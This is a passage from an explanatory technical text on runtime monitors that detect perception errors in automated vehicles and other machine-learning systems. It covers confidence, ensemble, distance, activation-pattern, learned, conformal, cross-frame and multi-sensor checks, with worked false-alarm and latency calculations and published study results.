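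With two classes, softening lowers the score but doesn't change which images a monitor can separate. The images keep the same ranking, so any threshold on the softened score corresponds to some threshold on the original one. With more classes, the ranking can change, because the softened score depends more on how the raw outputs for all the other classes are spread.

ODIN, the method behind the confidence monitor in the 2021 benchmark, alters the image slightly to raise the highest score and then runs the network again. The score tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The extra computation helps explain why the monitor took 25 milliseconds when the classification took less than one.

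A detector's confidence scores can be worse than random guessing at revealing missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) studied a lidar-based detector on recorded city drives. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, then tested whether a low maximum confidence score in a frame indicated a miss. The AUROC was 0.436, below the 0.5 of random guessing. Their likely explanation is that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so the detector has more chances to give one a high score even if it misses another.

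### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. If they disagree about an image, at least some of them must be wrong. Where p̄ is the average of the M networks' probabilities, a common measure of disagreement is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), with H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p.

H is the entropy. With two classes, it ranges from zero for a completely confident answer to one bit for an even split. If five networks all give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5, H(p̄) is 1, the average entropy is also 1, and I is zero. The image is ambiguous, and the networks' predictions match. If three networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01, H(p̄) is 0.97, the average entropy is only 0.08, and I is 0.89. Each network is confident, but which answer it favors evidently depends on chance in training.

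The computation an ensemble requires grows with the number of networks. If one network takes 20 milliseconds, five in sequence take 100, which is the whole interval between frames at ten predictions a second. Running them in parallel takes about five times the hardware. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training and storing extra networks by running one network repeatedly with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time, but each run is still a complete pass through the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups both techniques with conformal prediction as ways to estimate uncertainty without relying on the model's own confidence score.

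Networks that learned from the same images often make the same mistakes. If few pedestrians in the training data stood beside bollards, all five networks may label this one as a post, so the ensemble would show almost no disagreement. In the sunlit scene, the networks may disagree even though their average answer is right, which would cause a false alarm.

### Distance from the training data

Another group of checks measures how far the network's inner activity is from what the training data produced. For one neuron, the monitor can store the mean and standard deviation of its values in training and flag any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Checking neurons one by one overlooks how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

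D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of neuron values for the new image, μ is their mean in training, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together.

Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that gives both a value of 2 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1, which is not unusual. An image that gives 2 for one and −2 for the other has a distance of 8.9, because the two neurons almost never moved in opposite directions during training. A separate check on each neuron would accept both images.

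With 512 neuron values, the formula requires about 262,000 multiplications per class, which take a fraction of a millisecond on a modern processor. The threshold is harder to justify. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Cheng and colleagues advise against assuming a normal distribution without evidence. They recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at most one value in nine lies that far out. At ten checks a second on a single neuron, there would be a false flag about every 37 seconds under a normal distribution, but up to about one a second under Chebyshev's inequality.

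Distance measures how unusual an input is. The monitor would probably flag the sunlit pedestrian and accept the one labelled as a post. A network usually predicts "post" because its internal activity resembles the activity that posts produce, so the distance from the stored posts is small.

Yatbaz and colleagues compared two ways of detecting frames with missed objects, using the same features for both. Scoring each frame by its distance from the 50 most similar error-free training frames gave an AUROC of 0.617. Training a small network on frames with and without misses gave 0.679.

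### Stored activation patterns

Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor that stores the on-off patterns that the training data produces in a layer of neurons. It raises an alert when a new image produces a pattern it hasn't stored. If the layer has six neurons, a stored pattern might be 101101, where 1 means on and 0 means off.

Requiring an exact match is too strict, because a harmless change in the image can switch a neuron on or off. Engineers can therefore let the monitor accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most κ positions, a count known as the Hamming distance. With κ = 1, the monitor also accepts 101001, which differs from the stored pattern in one position. The number of accepted patterns grows quickly with the size of the layer. With 40 neurons and κ = 2, the monitor accepts 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns for each stored one. A large κ reduces false alarms, but the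 monitor may then accept patterns that no sound prediction produced.

On-off patterns also omit how active each neuron was. Box monitors instead store the lowest and highest values each neuron reached on the training images, add a small margin, and flag any image that puts a neuron outside its range. A single box can enclose a lot of empty space between groups of training images, so later versions sort the images into clusters and build a box for each.

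If the stored examples include training images that the model got wrong, the monitor will accept similar mistakes later. When Guérin and colleagues removed those images before building the boxes, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alerts that were right stayed at 68 per cent. The test sets contained many altered images and unknown objects, so the same monitor would do worse on an ordinary drive.

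Looking up a pattern is quick, and a graphics processor can compare a new pattern with many stored ones at once. The box monitor in the 2021 benchmark still took 53 milliseconds per image, so the time depends heavily on the software and on any earlier processing of the features. Like the distance checks, a stored-pattern check is likely to miss the error when the pedestrian is labelled as a post, since her image probably produces a pattern already stored from images of real posts.

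### Monitors trained on the model's mistakes

A learned error monitor uses examples of failure as well as the examples of normal operation used by the methods so far. Engineers run the trained detector on labelled images that were not used in its training and record whether it makes an error on each one. They then train a second, smaller network to predict these errors from signals inside the detector. This second network does not need labels on the road.

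If real errors are scarce, engineers can create more by deliberately degrading the data. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor trained this way to predict the safety risk of a model's output, and reports initial experiments on speed signs.

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) built an error monitor for camera-based detectors. It averages the activity of each channel in four of the detector's layers, and a small network learns how much weight to give each layer. An image counts as an error if the detector missed at least one labelled vehicle or person. They tested the monitor with the detectors DETR and Faster R-CNN on driving images from KITTI and BDD100K, and compared it with a monitor trained only on the detector's confidence scores.

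| Detector and images | AUROC, inner layers | AUROC, confidence scores | Error images missed by the inner-layer monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.912 | 0.854 | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.842 | 0.735 | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.805 | 0.798 | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.716 | 0.701 | 3.1% |

These results are clearly better than random, and the monitor runs in less than a millisecond. On BDD100K, the larger and more varied collection, the inner layers added little to the confidence scores. That agrees with what Advani and colleagues found for lane mapping.

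The monitor in the last row missed only 3.1 per cent of the error images, but it must also have flagged at least 26 per cent of the error-free images. Keser and Knoll do not report its false-alarm rate; 26 per cent is the lowest rate consistent with its miss rate and its AUROC of 0.716. With DETR on KITTI, the monitor had the highest AUROC but missed 21 per cent of the error images, whereas an older monitor that used only the last layer missed 6 per cent at its chosen threshold. A monitor with a high AUROC still needs a threshold that suits the job.

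Keser and Knoll attribute some false alarms to gaps in the labels. But in their two examples, the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle. It had missed no object in these images, so the alarms were still false.

Missed objects in lidar data are harder to detect. Yatbaz and colleagues summarised each channel of the detector's inner layers with five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Computing them takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics processor. Their best single-frame monitor reached an AUROC of 0.686, and using four frames raised this only to 0.704. When set to catch 80 per cent of the frames with a miss, the single-frame version also flagged 53.5 per cent of the frames without one, and this rose to 81.8 per cent when it was set to catch 95 per cent.

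How well a monitor works also depends on the signals it uses. Salvi and colleagues trained several standard classifiers to predict missed objects from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and simple measures of image quality. Two of them did about as well as random guessing. These signals describe the scene as a whole, but a miss often depends on a local detail, such as a person half hidden behind a van.

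Of the checks described so far, only a learned monitor could be expected to flag the pedestrian beside the bollards, and only if its training examples included similar mistakes. It can also learn to accept bright images if the detector usually handled them well. But it has no examples of kinds of error that nobody has found yet, and engineers may have to retrain it whenever they update the detector, since the new version will make different mistakes.

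### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Engineers first take n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. They then sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. For a new image, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. If the new image and the n examples are exchangeable, then

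P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. If q is 0.90, every class with a probability of at least 0.10 enters the set. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.40 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "post" therefore gives the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the car can slow down for either. While driving, the car only has to make a few comparisons, which take far less than a millisecond.

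A monitor can treat a large set as a sign of uncertainty and raise an alert, but it would miss errors that produce small sets. For the pedestrian beside the bollards, the classifier gave "post" 0.98, so no other class reaches 0.10 and the set is {post}. This set contains only one class, so it would not trigger an alert, even though the class is wrong. The guarantee allows up to 5 per cent of sets to omit the correct class, which could mean 1,800 wrong sets an hour at ten predictions a second. A much smaller α would make wrong sets rarer, but it would also make the sets larger, and the car would then have to treat many posts as possible pedestrians.

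The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If pedestrians make up a tenth of the objects, the sets could reach 95 per cent overall while containing the correct class for 97.8 per cent of other objects but only 70 per cent of pedestrians. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, but they then need enough labelled examples of each. The guarantee does not apply to the sunlit scene, because such a bright image is not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

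For object detectors, conformal methods can widen each predicted box so that it covers the real object at a chosen rate, but they only work where the detector has already produced a box. A related technique, conformal risk control, sets the detector's confidence threshold so that the average share of missed objects stays below a limit. This reduces how often misses happen but does not identify which frames contain them.

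### Three monitors on a landing approach

Each check covers different errors, so engineers might combine several in the hope of catching most of them. Dario and colleagues tried this with a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the system's design range. Another checked whether the image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges were within their usual ranges. A box monitor compared the values in the detector's last layer with those for correct detections in training.

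The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the detector had not seen before. The detector made an error on 20.2 per cent of them, under a strict rule for how closely its box had to fit the runway. The percentages below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
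| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught about half of all errors. If they had rejected images at random, about 20 per cent of the rejections would have been correct, and the checks on position and image properties were correct barely more often than that. Only the box monitor, which used the detector's own activity, did clearly better, and it caught just one error in five.

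The ranking of the checks reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With mild random noise, the image-property monitor rejected 99.8 per cent of the images because they were unusual, as in the example of the sunlit pedestrian, although the detector was right on 68 per cent of them. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the box monitor caught only about 6 per cent of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

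### Why most alerts are false

In that runway test, one image in five was wrong. Dangerous errors in a working car should be much rarer, and this makes even a good monitor's alerts unreliable. Suppose that one prediction in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the sound predictions. At ten predictions a second, an hour contains:

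| | Predictions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerously wrong | 36 | 34 |
| Sound | 35,964 | 360 |
| Total | 36,000 | 394 |

Only 34 of the 394 alerts are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if π is the share of dangerous predictions, r the share of them that the monitor catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

An alert raises the probability of a dangerous error from 0.1 per cent to almost 9 per cent. But the car has to respond about 11 or 12 times for each error it catches, and a false alarm comes every ten seconds on average. Braking hard that often would itself be dangerous. A milder response, such as easing off the accelerator or checking another sensor, might be acceptable.

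Catching the last 5 per cent of errors would add only two correct alerts an hour, so it would hardly change the share of alerts that are right. Lowering the false-positive rate would matter much more. For half the alerts to be right, that rate would have to fall to about 0.095 per cent, which would still leave 34 false alarms an hour. If only one prediction in a million were dangerous, about one in 10,500 of the original monitor's alerts would be right.

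No published result above comes close to catching 95 per cent of errors with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. When it caught 95 per cent, the single-frame lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues also flagged 81.8 per cent of the frames without errors. In their test, 15 per cent of frames contained a miss, so about 17 per cent of its alerts would be correct. If the same rates held with one error in 1,000 predictions, about 0.12 per cent of alerts would be correct, and the monitor would raise more than 29,000 false alarms an hour.

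The comparison is a little unfair, because these monitors had to find any missed object, not just dangerous ones. Roughly four in ten of the images that Salvi and colleagues used contained a missed object, but only about half a per cent contained a hazardous miss. An alert about a distant parked car can be correct and still give the driver no reason to brake, so counting such alerts makes a monitor look more useful in a test than it would be on the road.

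False alarms would also cluster. A shadow that triggers an alert in one frame will probably trigger it in the next few, so 360 flagged frames in an hour may belong to a few dozen episodes. This clustering is less exhausting for a driver, but it makes waiting for a second alert remove fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent.

### Almost no latency, for the errors that raise an alert

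Per-prediction checks have almost no latency. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 centimetres during a one-millisecond check and 1.4 metres during a 100-millisecond ensemble check. At 70 km/h, with the pedestrian 40 metres away, a lidar monitor that waits for five mismatches is too late, but a fast per-prediction check can still meet the deadline. If the alert has to come on the first faulty frame, the Shewhart result means that earlier independent scores would not have helped.

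This speed applies only to errors that the check flags. If the threshold accepts the pedestrian labelled as a post, the check raises no alert. A monitor with a published latency of one millisecond may therefore still miss most dangerous errors.

The monitor may be only slightly more likely to catch an error that persists over several frames. With DETR on BDD100K, Keser and Knoll's monitor missed 13.2 per cent of the error images. If its results on successive frames were independent, it would miss the same error three times in a row only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a monitor that misses an error in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. In the worst case, it would raise an alert immediately for 87 per cent of persistent errors and never for the other 13 per cent. The test scored each image separately, so it did not measure how close a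 moving car would come to this worst case.

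## Checks across frames and sensors

A monitor that examines one camera frame at a time does not use other evidence that a car usually has, such as data from other sensors, a record of the last few seconds, and the physical limits on how objects move. Comparing a prediction with this evidence can expose a confident error on an ordinary-looking image, such as the pedestrian labelled as a post. However, the evidence can take time to arrive, and it can be wrong in the same way as the prediction.

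### A second sensor

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short functions that take a model's inputs and outputs and return a score above zero when something looks wrong. One function compares a lidar detector with a camera detector. It projects each three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and counts the lidar boxes that don't overlap any camera box. If the lidar detector finds a pedestrian and the camera detector misses her, the function returns 1 on the first faulty frame.

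The function ignores camera boxes that have no lidar match, so engineers who also want to catch objects the lidar missed have to add the reverse comparison. Across four applications, 88 to 100 per cent of the cases that such functions flagged were real errors, often including ones the model had made with high confidence. These figures don't show how many errors the functions missed.

A mismatch shows that at least one sensor's output is wrong, but not which one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that runs one model on camera images and another on lidar data. The camera model classified a poster as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle there. A monitor that always used the lidar model's result would correctly reject the poster but miss a black car whose surface absorbs the laser light.

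*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using earlier frames to decide which sensor is wrong when sensors disagree. A model would predict the current scene from those frames and the car's own motion, and the sensor that deviated more from the prediction would more likely be the faulty one. This is an optional extension of the paper's main method. It would help most when a sensor has just failed, because after several seconds the sensor's errors would also have affected the earlier frames used for the prediction.

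Two sensors can also appear to disagree because they measured at different times. At 50 km/h, the distance to a standing pedestrian shrinks by 1.39 metres in a tenth of a second. A lidar reading of 40 metres and a radar reading of 38.6 metres taken a tenth of a second later therefore agree, but a monitor that ignored the delay and allowed a difference of at most one metre would raise a false alarm. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) represents measurements as intervals that allow for uncertainty in both value and time. Wider intervals cause fewer false alarms but hide small errors.

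### Limits on motion and on changes of class

Suppose engineers assume that a pedestrian moves at no more than 8 m/s and that the detector's position error is at most half a metre per frame. If frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the pedestrian's reported position can change by at most 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8 metres between frames. A check based on this limit flags a three-metre jump immediately but usually misses a one-metre error.

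Similar rules cover an object's class. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example from earlier work, in which a detector that reports a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should still report a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. A violation can appear within a tenth of a second. Kang and colleagues note that similar errors contributed to a fatal crash of an automated car.

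A monitor can also compare two outputs of the same model. Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the two match. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the path did move left relative to the lane. With the language model Opus 5.5 as judge, the monitor reached an F1 score of 0.82 when it measured paths relative to the lane and 0.61 when it used raw coordinates. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of inconsistencies found, and 1 is perfect.

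All these rules test for contradictions, so none of them raises an alert if a model labels a pedestrian as a post in every frame, outputs a steady position and plans a path that fits its reasoning.

### An object that vanishes and returns

Kang and colleagues give the example of a car that a detector finds in one video frame, misses in the next and finds again in the third. A consistency rule can catch this in four steps, shown here for the pedestrian:

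1. The monitor matches her box in the current frame with a box two frames earlier, using their positions or a tracker's identity number.
2. It estimates where she was in the frame between them. If she was 40 metres away and is now 37.2 metres away, she should have been about 38.6 metres away.
3. It looks for a box near that position in the middle frame.
4. If there is none, it flags the middle frame as a probable miss.

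The flag comes 0.1 seconds after the miss. Engineers can extend the rule to longer gaps by comparing frames that are further apart, but the monitor still cannot flag the miss until the object returns. By then the error is over, so the rule cannot trigger braking during the miss. It is more useful for improving the model. Kang and colleagues used the inferred boxes and similar corrections as training labels, which improved model quality by up to 46 per cent in relative terms without further human labelling.

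A monitor can avoid the wait by raising an alert as soon as an object vanishes. Antonante and colleagues suggest such a test, with an exception for objects that leave the sensor's field of view. The test flags the first missed frame, but it also raises an alert when the pedestrian walks behind a parked van. Neither rule applies to a pedestrian the detector has never found, because she has no earlier box.

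Trackers that fill short gaps face a similar choice about how long to keep an object after the detector misses it. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confidently detected object through at most two consecutive missed detector frames. Limits of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because boxes remained after the objects had gone. Without such a rule, if a tracker deletes an object after one miss and needs several new detections before reporting it again, a one-frame miss becomes a gap of several frames.

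Engineers can also train a monitor on sequences instead of writing rules. Yatbaz and colleagues tested lidar monitors set to catch 95 per cent of frames with a miss. The single-frame version also flagged 81.8 per cent of frames without a miss, while the four-frame version flagged 75.9 per cent. For a version with more inputs, the share fell from 82.6 per cent with one frame to 77.4 per cent with eight, which cover 3.5 seconds in their data. Using sequences reduced false alarms, but not enough to make the monitor practical at that setting.

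### Diagnostic graphs

With more than two sources, a monitor can often work out which one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues do this with a diagnostic graph, which links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program, which detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar and then fuses the results. The three detection modules and the fusion module can each be faulty, and each module's output can have three kinds of fault: a missed or ghost obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, or a wrong class. This makes 16 possible faults.

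The monitor compares every pair of outputs for each kind of output fault, which gives 6 × 3 = 18 tests. To look for missed and ghost obstacles, it counts the obstacles each output reports in the area both sensors cover. The test fails if the counts differ.

Suppose only the camera misses the pedestrian. The counts differ in the three tests that involve the camera and match in the other three. Antonante and colleagues use three kinds of algorithm to infer the faults from such a pattern:

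- One finds the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. A camera fault explains all three.
- Another finds the most probable set, using how common each fault is and how reliable each test is. If a test detects a fault in either output with a probability of 0.9 and has a 0.05 probability of a false alarm for each sound output, it still passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 when only the camera is wrong.
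- The last is a neural network that learns from examples to name the faults directly.

Apollo drove through ten difficult simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The probabilistic algorithm correctly judged whether each fault was present 93.3 per cent of the time, or 93.6 per cent when the graph also linked two successive moments. These figures look high partly because most possible faults are absent at any moment. A simple rule that always treated the less reliable of two disagreeing sources as faulty reached 92.4 per cent.

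The simple rule of raising an alert whenever any test failed correctly determined whether anything was wrong 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the probabilistic algorithm, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car that needs to brake quickly could therefore use this rule and diagnose the fault later.

The probabilistic algorithm took about 0.8 milliseconds on a single graph, but the tests ran only once every 0.3 seconds. An error that began just after a test could go unnoticed for 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in that time.

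In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the radar detected it, but the camera and lidar detectors did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop, so the alarm left ample time. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. For a few metres the camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A fallback that braked only during the alarm would have released the brakes with the deer still ahead.

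Antonante and colleagues ran this scenario ten times in different light and weather. The alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The published times are measured from the alarm to the collision, so they do not give the detection latency.

### How many faults a graph can identify

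Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapt a result from the 1960s about computers that test one another. To identify any t faulty units among n, the system needs

n ≥ 2t + 1,

and at least t other units must test each unit. These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Two sensors can reveal a fault but never identify it, while three can identify one if they all test one another. Five units in a ring, each testing only the next, satisfy the inequality for two faults. But only one other unit tests each of them, so the system can identify only one fault.

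For the Apollo graph, the guaranteed number depends on how the tests respond to wrong outputs. It is five faults if every test fails whenever either output is wrong, and three if a test may pass when both are wrong. If a test may pass even when only one output is wrong, no number is guaranteed.

These numbers cover fewer missed detections than they seem to, because each time a sensor misses a pedestrian, that counts as two faults, one in the output and one in the module that produced it. Three faults can all come from one sensor, but if two sensors miss the same pedestrian, there are four faults. If those sensors are the camera and lidar, their counts match, and the four tests that compare either of them with the radar or the fused output fail. The same four tests would fail if the camera and lidar were right and the other two outputs were wrong. The guarantee for five faults doesn't cover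 this case, because it assumes that the camera–lidar test would also fail.

Even the guarantee for three faults can be too optimistic. If the camera misses the pedestrian but falsely detects an object elsewhere, the counts match even though only the camera is wrong. The position test would probably catch that combination. The fused output isn't independent evidence either, because Apollo calculates it from the other three.

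### Waiting for more flags

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alert only when it has flagged k of the last n frames. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example flagged 1 per cent of sound predictions, or about 360 an hour. If these flags are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 frames an hour, a monitor that requires three consecutive flags would therefore raise a false alert about once in 28 hours. This requirement delays each alert by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

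That delay applies only if the monitor flags every faulty frame. If it misses some, the delay is longer, as the table shows. The table gives the average delay from the first faulty frame, assuming that flags are independent.

| Alert rule | False alarms | Delay if the monitor flags 95% of faulty frames | Delay if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 360 an hour | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |
| Three in a row | one in 28 hours | 0.23 s | 1.3 s |
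| Three of the last five | one in 5 hours | 0.22 s | 0.63 s |

With the pedestrian 40 metres away, an alert had to come within the first 14 faulty frames. If the monitor flags half the faulty frames, requiring three flags in a row misses this deadline for 35 per cent of persistent faults. Requiring three of the last five misses it for 8 per cent but raises more false alarms. Neither rule can detect a fault that lasts only one or two frames.

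The reduction in false alarms depends heavily on false flags being independent, but they tend to come in runs, as in the earlier example of a shadow. Let c be the chance that the frame after a false flag is also falsely flagged, with 1 per cent of sound frames still flagged overall. The hour then contains 360(1 − c) separate runs, and 360(1 − c)c² of them last at least three frames.

| Chance that a false flag repeats | Episodes an hour | Episodes that last three frames |
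|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 356 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 324 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 180 | 45 |
| 90% | 36 | 29 |

Even a 10 per cent chance that an error repeats makes false alarms about 90 times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent. At 90 per cent, confirmation removes only about a fifth of the episodes, and a false alarm still occurs every two minutes. Errors also cluster in real recordings. *Following the Flow* (2026) studied small objects recorded by event cameras, which register changes in brightness, and found that its comparison detectors produced short runs of hits separated by frequent gaps.

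Confirmation by another sensor can be faster because it doesn't require waiting for further frames. If a camera check and a lidar check each flag 1 per cent of sound frames independently, both flag the same sound frame about 3.6 times an hour. If each catches 95 per cent of errors independently, both catch the same error about 90 per cent of the time. These figures are also optimistic, because spray or fog can affect both sensors at once.

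### The case for ignoring isolated errors

If isolated errors were harmless, the delay from confirmation would matter less. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue along these lines:

1. Machine-learning models rarely exceed 99 per cent accuracy, so even a good one is wrong about once in 100 predictions.
2. Engineers design safety-critical systems without a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone can cause an accident. Kaakai and Raffi cite aviation guidelines as an example.
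3. A single wrong prediction therefore cannot directly cause a dangerous event.
4. A persistent error can, because another part may fail while it lasts.
5. Monitors therefore need to consider time and look for persistent errors.

A calculation supports the fourth step. If a backup fails once in 100 hours, the chance that it fails during an error lasting one frame is about one in 3.6 million, while the chance that it fails during a ten-minute error is one in 600.

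The third step follows from the second only if the rest of the system can tolerate a wrong prediction. Kaakai and Raffi base the second step on their industrial experience and call it an assumption. It describes how a system should work, and engineers have to show that each system does work that way.

One proposal is to monitor at three timescales. Present-time monitoring checks whether the current input or output is within its limits. Near-past monitoring checks a chosen period of recent data for patterns such as an output that starts to oscillate, which takes several readings to confirm. Near-future monitoring extends a trend to predict whether the output will soon leave its limits. A controller then combines the monitor's result with the model's output.

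Their paper reports results only for present-time monitoring. The monitored model helps a human inspector at a Renault factory judge photographs of welds on rear axles. The monitor checked the photographs for blur and unusual brightness. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated it on 11,000 images and found that it caught between 90 and 100 per cent of the clearly degraded ones, depending on the kind of degradation. Between 68 and 79 per cent of its alarms were correct. The test measured detection of degraded images, not of wrong judgements about welds, and did not cover persistence.

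### A ghost, a post and a mammogram

Suppose that, in a single frame, a car's detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. If the planner recalculates its path in every frame, it cancels the braking request a tenth of a second later, before the brakes respond. But if emergency braking always continues until the car stops, one wrong prediction stops the car in about 2.5 seconds, and a vehicle behind may hit it. The assumption of no single point of failure is false for a car that brakes this way.

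Requiring three detections before emergency braking would solve this problem but would also delay braking for real pedestrians by 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 70 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 metres away has slightly less than 0.2 seconds to spare if it is to stop in time.

Near-past monitoring of the output would miss the error with the pedestrian beside the bollards. The classifier labels her as a post in every frame, so its outputs look steady and plausible. Kaakai and Raffi want monitors to find this kind of persistent error, which is more dangerous than a brief one but no easier to detect by comparing frames. Finding it requires different evidence, such as a radar that detects her first step.

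If a model reads a mammogram once and misses a cancer, there is no next frame to correct the error, which can affect the patient for a year or more. The check has to come from another source, such as a second reader or an earlier scan. Similarly, when the model at Renault passes a bad weld, the human inspector has to catch it. Renault introduced the model partly because the inspectors' attention was likely to decline when nearly every weld was good.

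Other medical data do come as a sequence. Kang and colleagues describe models that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an electrocardiogram. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for a diagnosis, so a model that switches rapidly between "normal" and "fibrillation" is probably wrong. A monitor can use this rule because atrial fibrillation leaves enough time to wait for more signal.

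The argument therefore holds for systems that can tolerate a wrong prediction and soon get another chance to predict correctly. A car with a good tracker often meets both conditions when it misses an object in one frame, but it may not when it detects a ghost (an object that isn't there).

### Faults that the model and monitor share

Redundancy helps most when the sources fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, both miss one in 10,000. If the lidar instead misses a tenth of the pedestrians the camera misses, perhaps because something partly hides them, both miss one in 1,000. Kaakai and Raffi list the absence of such shared failures as a design principle for monitors.

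Shared faults can be hard to see in a diagram of the system. Ratasich and colleagues built a small robot that checks its distance to the nearest obstacle by comparing five estimates. Three of them depend on the same lidar, so a lidar error would corrupt all three, and a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. Shared training data can have a similar effect, as in the earlier example of five networks that all label a pedestrian as a post.

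Separate sensors do not remove the dependence entirely. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied a simulated car in which the neural network that drove and the conventional safety monitor used separate sensors. The monitor used lidar to brake before collisions. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 scenarios. The network first drove without the monitor, and they then replayed the same drives with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The table shows the results in normal traffic.

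| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42 per cent, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe. Training had mostly removed the kinds of crash that the monitor could prevent, so it could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 network crashed 26 per cent less often than the stage 2 network when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did.

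In the earlier formula for unprotected faults, λ(1 − P(T ≤ D)), training reduced both λ, the rate of dangerous faults, and P(T ≤ D), the share of them that the monitor caught in time. Engineers who measured this share at stage 2 and assumed it was the same at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual figure was 0.174.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their simulated car crashed far more often than any real one, and they tested versions from only one training process. The simulation also ignored any harm from unnecessary braking, so the monitor could never cause a crash. Even so, a manufacturer cannot assume that a monitor tested with one version of a model will protect the next version equally well. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers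 need to test the model and monitor together after every change to the model.

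## Forecasting a failure before it happens

Comparing frames or sensors can expose an error only after the model has made it. A forecasting monitor is meant to raise an alert before the failure, and the time between the alert and the failure is called the lead time. Kaakai and Raffi's near-future monitoring is a simple version that extends a trend to predict when an output will leave its limits.

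### What counts as the failure

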